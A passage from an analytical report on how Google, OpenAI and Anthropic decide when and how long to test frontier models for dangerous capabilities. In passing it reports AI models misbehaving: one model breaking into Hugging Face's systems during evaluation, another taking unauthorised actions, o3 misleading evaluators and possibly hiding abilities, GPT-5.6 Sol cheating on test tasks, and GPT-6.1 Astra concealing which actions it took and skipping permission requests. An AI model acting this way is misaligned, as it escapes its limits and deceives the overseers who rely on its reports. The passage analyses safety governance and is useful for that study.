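| Machine learning engineering (MLE-Bench) | 42.6% | 63.9% |
| Varied coding tasks (SWE-Bench Pro) | 54.2% | 58.7% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld-Verified) | 76.2% | 83.0% |
| Interpreting charts without tools (CharXiv) | 83.3% | 85.2% |

Google acknowledged that 3.6 Flash "excels at agents and coding" but concluded that it had no meaningful new capabilities or material performance gains "with respect to the domains outlined in our Frontier Safety Framework". The framework has separate tests for whether performance has risen and whether Google believes the rise matters, but the card combines them into a single finding. As the rule is worded, a jump from 12% to 49% looks like a material increase. If so, the decision not to repeat the full assessment would rest entirely on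 Google's belief that the increase did not undermine its earlier reasoning.

According to the card, Google's new testing included general benchmarks, automated checks of whether the model followed its content policies, and manual testing by specialists that covered child safety and other content rules. Because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, Google did additional testing in that domain and found the model below the critical level, but gave no score. Google named no new test for chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, AI research or the model's ability to evade oversight. It referred to "our assessments" without identifying them, so it may have run some of the optional lighter tests.

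The omission of AI research stands out because machine learning engineering is close to the work that Google's thresholds in that domain cover. Still, doing well on a benchmark of engineering tasks requires far less than automating a research team. The card also left out two reasoning tests, Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2. In May, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) had shown the previous Flash model trailing 3.1 Pro on both, so 3.1 Pro may have remained stronger at some kinds of reasoning.

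In August, Google fully assessed 3.6 Flash's successor and published the results in *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026). The new model did not reach the alert threshold for AI research. Because it was built on 3.6 Flash and scored higher on most benchmarks, Google's July judgment about AI research was probably right.

For chemical and biological weapons, Google found that 3.7 Flash had reached the alert threshold for the critical level, which 3.1 Pro had not. Some of the experts who tested 3.7 Flash obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both attack scenarios. Google still ruled out the critical level "with reasonable confidence", because average scores were modest and experts had to steer the model to get certain details. It also found that the model had not reached the lower, tracked level.

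The warning came from expert testing, which is not part of Google's screening. The 3.5 and 3.6 Flash model cards list no expert testing for weapons, so nobody outside Google can tell whether one of those models had already reached the alert threshold. On LABBench2, a test of biology research tasks, 3.6 Flash scored 76.1% and 3.7 Flash scored 82.1%, which is not a large difference. 3.7 Flash may also have reached the alert threshold partly because Google had changed its tests, since Google assessed 3.1 Pro before version 3.1 of the framework took effect. Google had strengthened 3.6 Flash's safeguards against weapons and cyber misuse anyway, which reduced the practical risk.

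Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) came out on 2 September, 20 days after the 3.7 card. It again found no material gain in the relevant domains and relied on the results for 3.7 Flash. In the 3.1 Pro card, Google had explained that it could assume the next models would stay below a critical level if the current one had not reached the alert threshold. Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached the alert thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, so Google could not make that assumption for either, although a full repeat so soon after the last release might still have found nothing new. The 3.8 card names no new test of dangerous capabilities, even for cyberattacks, where Google had done extra testing on both 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash because earlier models had reached the alert threshold.

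## OpenAI's decisions about which models its framework covers

OpenAI's rule for when to assess a model depends on how dangerous the model might be, while Anthropic and Google decide whether to reassess a model partly by how much it has improved. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI assesses any new or updated deployment that has a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. A Safeguards Report sets out the protections for a deployment and the evidence that they work. The framework doesn't set a testing interval or an amount of improvement that would trigger a test.

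In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December, and it was still using the High threshold to classify models in November.

### The forecast behind the rule

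The rule is circular because staff need an opinion about what the tests would find before they can decide whether to test a model. If they think the model has no plausible chance of reaching a threshold, they don't run the tests, so they get no result that could prove them wrong.

The staff's opinion still has some basis, because they know the model's size and how they trained it, and they can look at its scores on ordinary benchmarks. But a forecast like this is least reliable for a model that is much more capable than anyone expected, which is the kind of model the tests are meant to catch.

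OpenAI made a similar mistake in 2026, though it involved monitoring rather than testing. During an evaluation, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

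The framework also gives no number for "plausible". Suppose OpenAI releases 20 small models in a year, and each has a 2% chance of being above a threshold. If the chances are independent, there is about a 33% chance that at least one of the 20 is above a threshold, even though 2% could reasonably seem too low to justify much testing of any one model.

### What OpenAI has to cover

OpenAI limits its own discretion by listing examples of deployments that the framework covers:

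- every frontier model that it plans to release outside the company;
- any agentic system (one that carries out tasks on its own) that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use;
- any significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the change means that the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply;
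- incremental updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant" increases in capability. (A distilled model is a smaller model that a developer trains to imitate a larger one.)

The commitment on frontier models is the firmest, because OpenAI has to test them even if everyone at the company is sure they are harmless. But OpenAI never defines "frontier model" in the framework and gives only two examples, its reasoning models o1 and o3. A developer that wants to avoid testing a model can therefore argue that it isn't a frontier model, rather than that it has no plausible chance of reaching a safety threshold.

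The item on changes in use covers a case that Google's reassessment rule misses, in which an unchanged model becomes more dangerous because people can do more with it. The item on updates and distilled models is harder to apply, because staff have to notice an unexpected gain before they know to run the tests that would measure it.

If OpenAI has found that a model doesn't cross a High threshold, versions it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from that model will "ordinarily" need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. This default makes sense for a compressed copy, which is unlikely to be more capable than the original. It is less convincing for fine-tuning, which developers often use to add skills.

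The default probably matters less now than it did in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. The default doesn't apply in that domain to a model that OpenAI distils from a High model. Such a model may still fall outside the framework if an existing Safeguards Report covers the High-level risks and OpenAI sees no plausible chance that the model will reach Critical.

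When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, makes the final decision.

### From test scores to a decision

OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before release. For each test, it chooses in advance an indicative threshold, a score that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses, using its most capable settings and the best available supporting software, but OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities.

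Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report and submit it to the advisory group, which can respond in three ways:

1. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards.
2. If the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, it can find that the model has not crossed and recommend no further action.
3. It can ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert testing, laboratory studies or work by outside evaluators.

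A covered model can therefore complete the process with only a screening assessment. How safe this is depends on where OpenAI sets the indicative thresholds, which the framework doesn't disclose. OpenAI plans periodic deep dives to check that the automated tests are measuring the right things, but it gives no schedule.

The advisory group has limited power. OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. The group advises on release, and leadership makes the final decision. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". A committee of the board can review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

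Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. Outsiders have to rely on what OpenAI publishes. The company promises to release its findings and its reasoning for "major deployments", but does not promise to explain why it left a model out of the framework.

Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought version 2 explained more clearly than the previous version how tests and safeguards fit together, but he thought it wasn't much of a commitment, because OpenAI generally didn't say how much assurance its safeguards had to provide. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

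### GPT-4.5: the largest model, but "not a frontier model"

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, under the first version of the framework. In one sentence of the system card, OpenAI (2025) called it the company's largest language model and said that it "is not a frontier model". OpenAI reasoned that GPT-4.5 introduced no new frontier capabilities compared with the company's earlier reasoning models and did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of the preparedness tests.

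A TechCrunch article, reprinted as Kowatek's *OpenAI unveils GPT-4.5 ‘Orion,’ its largest AI model yet*, reported that OpenAI removed the sentence within hours of the release. Interconnects' newsletter article *GPT-4.5* also found that the updated card no longer contained it. Neither article gives a reason. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, published on 15 April 2025, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release" and listed GPT-4.5 as one of the releases for which it had done so.

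Within seven weeks, OpenAI had described GPT-4.5 both as a frontier model and as not one. Both descriptions are defensible. The model was at the frontier in size, since OpenAI had trained it with more computing power than any previous release, but it was behind the frontier in capability, at least on the tests OpenAI cared about most. Version 2 of the framework makes coverage depend on the word "frontier" without specifying which meaning applies.

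OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 despite the label, running automated preparedness tests during training and again on the launched model. GPT-4.5 solved 53% of high-school-level hacking challenges but only 2% of professional ones. OpenAI also found that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. The advisory group rated its overall risk as medium, a level that OpenAI has since dropped from the framework. A model can evidently trail the frontier and still have abilities that deserve attention. Outsiders know about GPT-4.5's abilities only because OpenAI tested the model and published the results.

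### GPT-4.1: no system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model" and that OpenAI would therefore not release a separate card for it (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025).

CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson responded to a request for clarification by pointing to the "plausible chance" rule. OpenAI had published that rule the day after GPT-4.1 came out, though staff may already have been working under it. The spokesperson also cited a 2023 blog post in which OpenAI planned to prioritise safety testing for models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". This standard is much narrower, and a company applying it literally could give low priority to its own best model whenever a competitor had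 a better one, however dangerous both were.

OpenAI was probably right that GPT-4.1 was below its thresholds. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 scored 5.5%, while o3-mini, which OpenAI had already released, scored 11% at its highest setting. Two days after the GPT-4.1 launch, OpenAI published a system card for two stronger models, o3 and o4-mini, and reported that the advisory group had found that neither reached a High threshold in any category.

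Comparisons with other models give mixed results. GPT-4.1 beat the larger GPT-4.5 on two sets of competition mathematics problems. It also scored 21.4 points higher than GPT-4o on a software engineering benchmark, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*. In its launch post, OpenAI claimed a state-of-the-art result on a test of understanding long videos. These results show how much the label depends on the choice of benchmark and reference model, though they don't suggest that GPT-4.1 could help build a weapon.

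Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told TechCrunch that the model's gains made a safety report more important, because a more sophisticated model could pose a higher risk. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was more concerned that the company had not been clear enough about backing away from an earlier commitment. He accepted that people could disagree about whether a company needs to test fine-tuned models, and thought it better for OpenAI to remove a commitment than to keep it and not follow it.

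Mowshowitz, in *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade*, thought the model added very little risk given what was already available. He assumed OpenAI had applied its usual safeguards but said he had no way of knowing. A cheaper and faster model can make some kinds of misuse practical for the first time, even if it is no smarter. He wanted at least a sentence confirming that OpenAI had run its tests and found no added risk, and he disliked the precedent.

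Mowshowitz's objection is the most persuasive, because OpenAI had a good argument available and didn't make it.

Researchers at SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, set up a financial adviser chatbot with 11 security instructions and ran more than 1,000 simulated tests. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off-topic and allow intentional misuse. OpenAI's scope rule concerns only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so these results don't show that OpenAI misapplied it. But system cards usually report on everyday failures too. By deciding that GPT-4.1 didn't need a card, OpenAI also withheld information that had little to do with catastrophic risk.

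Some of that information came out in May, when OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported that the model scored 0.96 on resisting jailbreaks written by people, but only 0.23 on an academic jailbreak test, below GPT-4o-mini and o3. Both scores measure refusals rather than underlying ability.

### Treating a model as above a threshold

OpenAI has also used its discretion cautiously. In the August 2025 GPT-5 system card, it treated the reasoning version of the model as High in biology and chemistry and applied the corresponding safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

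A year later, OpenAI did the same for a Critical threshold. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which it had not yet released. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. After more testing, it announced on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion before acting, it would have spent more than three weeks developing a Critical model under weaker controls.

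Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs and that OpenAI paused training for about two weeks. OpenAI now requires the monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on any model at least as capable as Sol. This rule is firmer than a forecast about danger, although someone still has to decide whether a new model is as capable as Sol.

"Cannot rule out" and "plausible chance" are nearly the same standard. If OpenAI can't rule out that a model reaches a threshold, the model presumably has a plausible chance of reaching it. They differ in when staff apply them. With Astra, staff already had worrying test results. When they decide whether the framework covers a model, they may not have tested it for a given danger, which makes that danger easier to rule out.

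The Astra case also went beyond what OpenAI had planned for. Version 2 of the framework gives detailed standards only for High. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and committed to halting development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. No new version appears to have been published before Astra's release, so OpenAI must have worked out its Critical safeguards outside the framework.

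### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to show how it complies with California's and the European Union's rules for advanced AI. It is a second document alongside the Preparedness Framework, which "remains the foundation" of OpenAI's approach. The new framework covers the models that those laws cover, and the legal definitions depend partly on the amount of computation used in training, so OpenAI can't take a model out of scope simply by deciding that it isn't a frontier model. By a measure based on computation, GPT-4.5 would have been the most likely of OpenAI's models at the time to qualify.

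The document also sets a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold through "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence. The Preparedness Framework already used the phrase for findings that a model had reached a threshold, and the new document explicitly extends it to findings that a model has not. Holistic judgment lets staff discount a flawed test, and OpenAI notes that a high score on some tests doesn't prove that a model has crossed a threshold. It also makes the decision hard for anyone else to check, because OpenAI doesn't specify how much weight each piece of evidence should get, so two people could agree on every score and still reach opposite conclusions.

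A more useful addition requires OpenAI to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. For example, OpenAI might judge a model acceptable because it can't complete a long laboratory protocol without expert correction. OpenAI could record that this justification might no longer hold if customers gained the ability to fine-tune the model or if a new software tool let it finish the protocol alone. Staff would then know what to watch for, and a reviewer could later check whether they had responded. But OpenAI doesn't promise to publish the conditions, so an outside reviewer might never see them.

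For models under the EU's rules, OpenAI will update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as further training or a serious incident, has materially undermined the justification. It may also run "lighter-touch" tests when it releases an updated model, but it doesn't commit to this.

Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. The exception for upcoming releases saves OpenAI from updating a report that will soon be out of date. But customers may keep using the older model after the new one is released, and the release doesn't correct a mistaken judgment about the older model.

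## Testing periods cut from months to days

The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google frameworks set no minimum time for testing a model before release. A developer can therefore run every test it promised and still learn less than it would with another month. On 11 April 2025, four days before OpenAI published version 2 of its framework, the Financial Times reported that the company had sharply cut its testing time.

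Eight people familiar with the process told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate new models, with fewer resources and less thorough tests (Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Some testers had less than a week, and one of them called the push "reckless" (City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). Testers had up to six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. One source said that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into that period (Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*).

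The newspaper also questioned how thorough the tests were. OpenAI had committed to testing for misuse by fine-tuning copies of its models, for example on biological data, to see how far a determined attacker could push them. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini mentioned a biological task that GPT-4o could solve after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for any newer model.

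Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said automated testing had made the process more efficient, but did not claim that testers still had months. It also said that no standard requires fine-tuning, and that it follows best practices and documents them openly.

Six months is probably too demanding a standard for later models, because GPT-4's testers had to invent many of their methods and later teams could reuse them. The two-month figure is more troubling because it measures how long it took to find the danger. But it comes from one anonymous source, and it counts calendar time without measuring how many people were looking or how hard.

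OpenAI had faced a similar complaint the year before. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that some members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush a new testing protocol for GPT-4o to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The story, reprinted in the Sun Journal, cited three people familiar with the matter. The team compressed the tests into one week (Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024)). OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began, and one of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held acknowledged that the launch had been stressful (Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*).

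The fixed launch date mattered more than the party. A company might plan a party because it honestly expects the model to pass. But with a fixed date, if the evidence is still ambiguous on the last day, staff have to either ask the company's leaders to postpone the launch or treat the result as a pass.

### What METR could learn about o3

METR tested o3 and the smaller o4-mini before OpenAI declared both models below High and released them on 16 April 2025, five days after the Financial Times report. METR wrote that it had tested them "in a relatively short time" and with only simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. It expected more elicitation to produce higher scores (TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*).

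METR had run into the same difficulty with o1-preview in 2024. The model did no better on METR's tasks than the best public model METR had already tested, but METR said it could not confidently put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. During its roughly ten days of access, small changes to the scaffold had raised the scores substantially. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable, so the recorded score reflected only what METR's staff had been able to get from the model in that time.

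The short testing period mattered for o3 because OpenAI's models were not far below the High threshold in at least one field, biology. By June 2025, OpenAI was preparing safeguards because its models were approaching that threshold, and in August it treated GPT-5 as having reached it. METR tested software and autonomy, so its caveat doesn't show that anyone missed a biological danger in o3. But if OpenAI's own biology testers also had only days, as the newspaper's sources said, they had little time to judge precisely how close o3 was to the threshold.

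More testing time would not have solved every problem. METR found o3 willing to mislead evaluation systems to get a better result, and warned that conventional tests could no longer reliably detect a model that hides its abilities, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest*. METR concluded that testing capabilities before release is not enough to manage the risk alone. Apollo Research separately tested o3 and o4-mini for strategic deception and sabotage.

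### Where the time goes

Heidecke's point about automation is correct for some of the work in a full assessment. Computers can run thousands of test questions overnight, score most of the answers, and rerun the whole set whenever the developer changes the model. A developer that has already built the tests can finish this part in days without losing much.

Building tools around a model takes longer the first time. Testers need a scaffold that suits the model, secure computers for it to work on, and realistic tasks for it to attempt. Much of this carries over from one model to the next, and a developer can help outsiders catch up. For the 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its own coding software and access to the model's raw reasoning.

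Elicitation is harder to speed up. Testers watch the model fail, work out why, change the prompt or the tools, and try again. Faster computers shorten each round, but testers can't design the next round until they understand the last one. Extra staff help most when there are several unrelated problems to investigate.

Reading transcripts, the records of what a model did during a test, can change the result completely. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model's cheating left METR with three very different estimates:

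| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

The margin of error on the middle estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, because excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Automated tools can flag suspicious runs, but a person still has to decide whether a clever shortcut breaks the rules, and in this case that decision changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20.

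METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable inference, but the test METR had designed for the purpose contributed little to it. Running the same tasks for another two weeks might not have helped, since METR needed longer tasks and ones that were harder to cheat on.

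A developer can finish expert testing sooner by hiring ten virologists for one day instead of one virologist for ten days, but each of the ten then has less time to learn how to get good answers out of the model. Laboratory studies are the hardest to shorten. If a procedure takes three weeks because cells have to grow, spending more won't speed it up.

Automation thus saves the most time on the tests that were already quickest. If OpenAI cut its testing to a few days in 2025, it could still have run the automated tests and perhaps some expert questioning, but not a new laboratory study.

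### When a short test is enough

A few days of testing can be enough to find a danger. When OpenAI first warned about Astra on 7 August 2026, it relied on expert assessments and on evaluations from "the past few days". It did not need six months of testing to justify caution, because one convincing demonstration of a dangerous skill is strong evidence that a model has it. Failing to get such a demonstration in a few days is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the skill.

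How much a shorter testing period weakens the finding depends partly on how far the model scored below the threshold. Further elicitation would have had to raise Claude Opus 5.5's score on Anthropic's engineering test by about half to reach the 85% threshold. A model that scored 80% might reach it with one better prompt.

It also helps to know whether scores were still rising when testing stopped. Suppose a model scores 40 in its first round of testing, against a threshold of 85, and three more rounds of elicitation add 12, 6 and 3 points. If the gains keep halving, the score will level off at about 64, and the testers can reasonably stop. But if the three rounds add 12, 11 and 12 points, the model is at 75 and still improving, and the testers have learned very little about its limit. METR's experience with o1-preview was closer to this second pattern. If a developer publishes only the final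 score, readers can't tell which pattern produced it.

A short test is also less harmful when the developer will apply the safeguards regardless of the result, as with Haiku 5.5's safeguards for known biological weapons, or when the model is a weaker version of one the developer has just assessed.

None of this applied well to o3. OpenAI presented it as a more capable model, had not placed it above any High threshold, and would soon be preparing for models that were above one. Testing o3 for only a few days weakened the declaration that it was below High more than equally short testing would have weakened one about GPT-4.1.

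### Testing periods disclosed in 2026

Developers and testers rarely publish the dates on which testing began and ended. Most of the public dates for 2026 are for OpenAI's models, and comparable dates for Anthropic, Google and xAI are hard to find.

| Model | Tester | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio | First access to preliminary findings, 26–30 October | 4 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio | Updated launch candidates to final report, 6–13 November | 7 days |
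| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | First warning of Critical cyber capability to confirmation, 7 August–1 September | 25 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Report published 26 June | Not stated |

SecureBio had 18 days in total, far longer than the periods described in 2025. But it had only a week with the versions closest to release, and it tested only biology. OpenAI was also building new protections during the 25 days for GPT-6 Astra, so that figure doesn't measure testing time alone. Two cases with known dates are too few to show that OpenAI has reversed the cuts.

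Some outside testers may now depend less on these windows. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture with "employee-like access" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Evaluators who work inside a company can follow a model through training instead of waiting for a nearly finished version. METR had argued in June that this kind of access was necessary to answer at least one question that a traditional pre-release test could not settle: whether models are simply getting better at evading the systems that monitor them.

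### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each chose to slow down more than once. They spent most of the added time on safeguards and on improving the models' behavior, and relatively little on finding out how capable the models were.

OpenAI acted first, immediately after one of its models broke into Hugging Face in July. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to attack and strengthen its own research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while staff used smaller runs to check how models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

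OpenAI gave two reasons, the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra, but told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that statement and called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI used the time to add monitoring. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. If those find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

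OpenAI spent part of August measuring Astra. It slowed the release to add safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and said it would ask government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model's capabilities. This delay came closer than any other that year to extending a full assessment.

Over the summer, Anthropic also paused some training work on unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that it reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems too, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This was sensible, because the tests had led to real break-ins, but it meant that Anthropic was temporarily not measuring the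 ability that had caused them. OpenAI had a milder version of the same problem, since it had to delay some of its evaluations of Astra until they met the new security standard. A company that has to secure its tests before running them needs a longer testing period to learn the same amount.

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken. She said it was also worse at asking permission before continuing with tasks, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI chose to work on the safety of future models instead, and released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later.

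Neither of Jain's reasons concerned a capability threshold. GPT-6.1's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had already reached Critical for cyberattacks, and OpenAI had released it with extra protections. GPT-6.1 failed because of how it used its abilities. OpenAI's ordinary internal testing caught the problem in time to cancel the launch, but a developer that looked only at dangerous capabilities could have missed it.

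Anthropic announced a six-week delay in pretraining its next model on 30 November, in Amodei's (2026) essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei argues that companies must slow down enough to get through a dangerous stage safely, though he still opposes stopping altogether. Anthropic moved the pretraining from November to January to better protect the model's weights, the learned settings that a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

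Anthropic postponed the start of training by six weeks, though several news reports described this as a delayed release. There was not yet a model to test, so testers could not have used the six weeks to measure its capabilities. The delay also does not guarantee that they will get more time once the model exists.

Amodei mentioned two other delays that affected finished models. Anthropic had held back the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers, the filters that detect misuse, were not yet good enough. It had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls. Johnson quotes no dates or durations for either delay.

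Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had estimated earlier that month that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, so six weeks in 2026 gives up roughly as much progress as twelve weeks would have in 2025. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which makes it harder to argue that investors will always punish a company for moving more slowly.

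Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. Fourteen days is about enough for one round of expert testing. GPT-4's testers found some of that model's dangerous capabilities two months into their work, so a 14-day wait would have ended well before then, while 60 to 90 days would have been long enough.

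## Safety tests run on a version other than the one released

A developer can give testers more time without delaying a release by starting tests earlier, on a checkpoint that is still changing. The version tested then differs from the one customers get. Developers keep refining a model after testing starts, often to make it better at following instructions or using tools. They add safety training, which mostly changes what the model refuses rather than what it knows. They also decide late which tools the model can use and how much computation it can spend on an answer. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said that the checkpoint, its settings and the grading are typically all still changing in the final days before a launch (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*).

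Settings alone can change a score greatly. While launching GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI raised its published score for the older GPT-5.6 Sol on a hacking benchmark from 5.5% to 11.5%. It then looked into reversing the change because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. Astra itself scored 63% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the standard supporting software and 99.9% with a more powerful set of tools. OpenAI published these figures to promote a product, not to justify a safety decision, but tests of dangerous abilities depend on the same settings. A reader therefore needs to know the checkpoint, the settings and the safeguards to identify which version a developer tested.

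### The objection and OpenAI's answer

In the Financial Times's April 2025 report on shortened testing, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff criticised the company for testing checkpoints rather than the final models, calling it "bad practice to release a model which is different from the one you evaluated", as quoted in Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, according to The Decoder.

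Read literally, the former employee's rule would force OpenAI to restart testing every time it fixed a problem the tests had found. That would give staff a reason not to fix small problems. But no one can assess OpenAI's answer without knowing what changed, since two checkpoints can share almost all their training and still differ in the one skill a test depends on. This may have happened with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released four months before the report.

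### Which version of o1 each tester had

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024. In the system card published that day, OpenAI (2024) described the model in its Preparedness Framework tests as "near-final" and said that METR had evaluated "an earlier checkpoint". Two weeks later, OpenAI (2024) added a passage naming two checkpoints, o1-near-final-checkpoint and o1-dec5-release, and listing which tests it had run on each. Together with the outside testers' reports, this gives a fairly full record:

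| Tests | Version of o1 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests of refusals, jailbreaks, false statements and bias | The 5 December release |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tests | Near-final checkpoint |
| Outside experts looking for harmful behavior | Near-final checkpoint in one passage, "various snapshots" in another |
| METR's tests of autonomy | "An earlier checkpoint" |
| Apollo Research's tests of scheming | A version labelled "o1-redteam" in the transcripts |
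| US and UK government institutes | An early version without the full safeguards |

OpenAI ran its everyday safety tests on the model that customers received, but ran the tests that decided the model's risk level on an earlier one. On 17 December, OpenAI replaced the 5 December version with an improved o1 and noted that the system card did not cover the new version.

According to OpenAI, the changes after the near-final checkpoint were incremental. The base model stayed the same, and further training made o1 better at following instructions and formatting its output correctly. OpenAI concluded that its earlier results still applied, but the added passage includes no repeated test to support this.

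The improvement in following instructions matters because of the hacking results. OpenAI gave o1 twelve attempts at each of more than a hundred challenges, and it did no better than o1-preview, the weaker model it replaced:

| Level of challenge | o1-preview | o1 (near-final) |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 50% | 46% |
| College | 25% | 13% |
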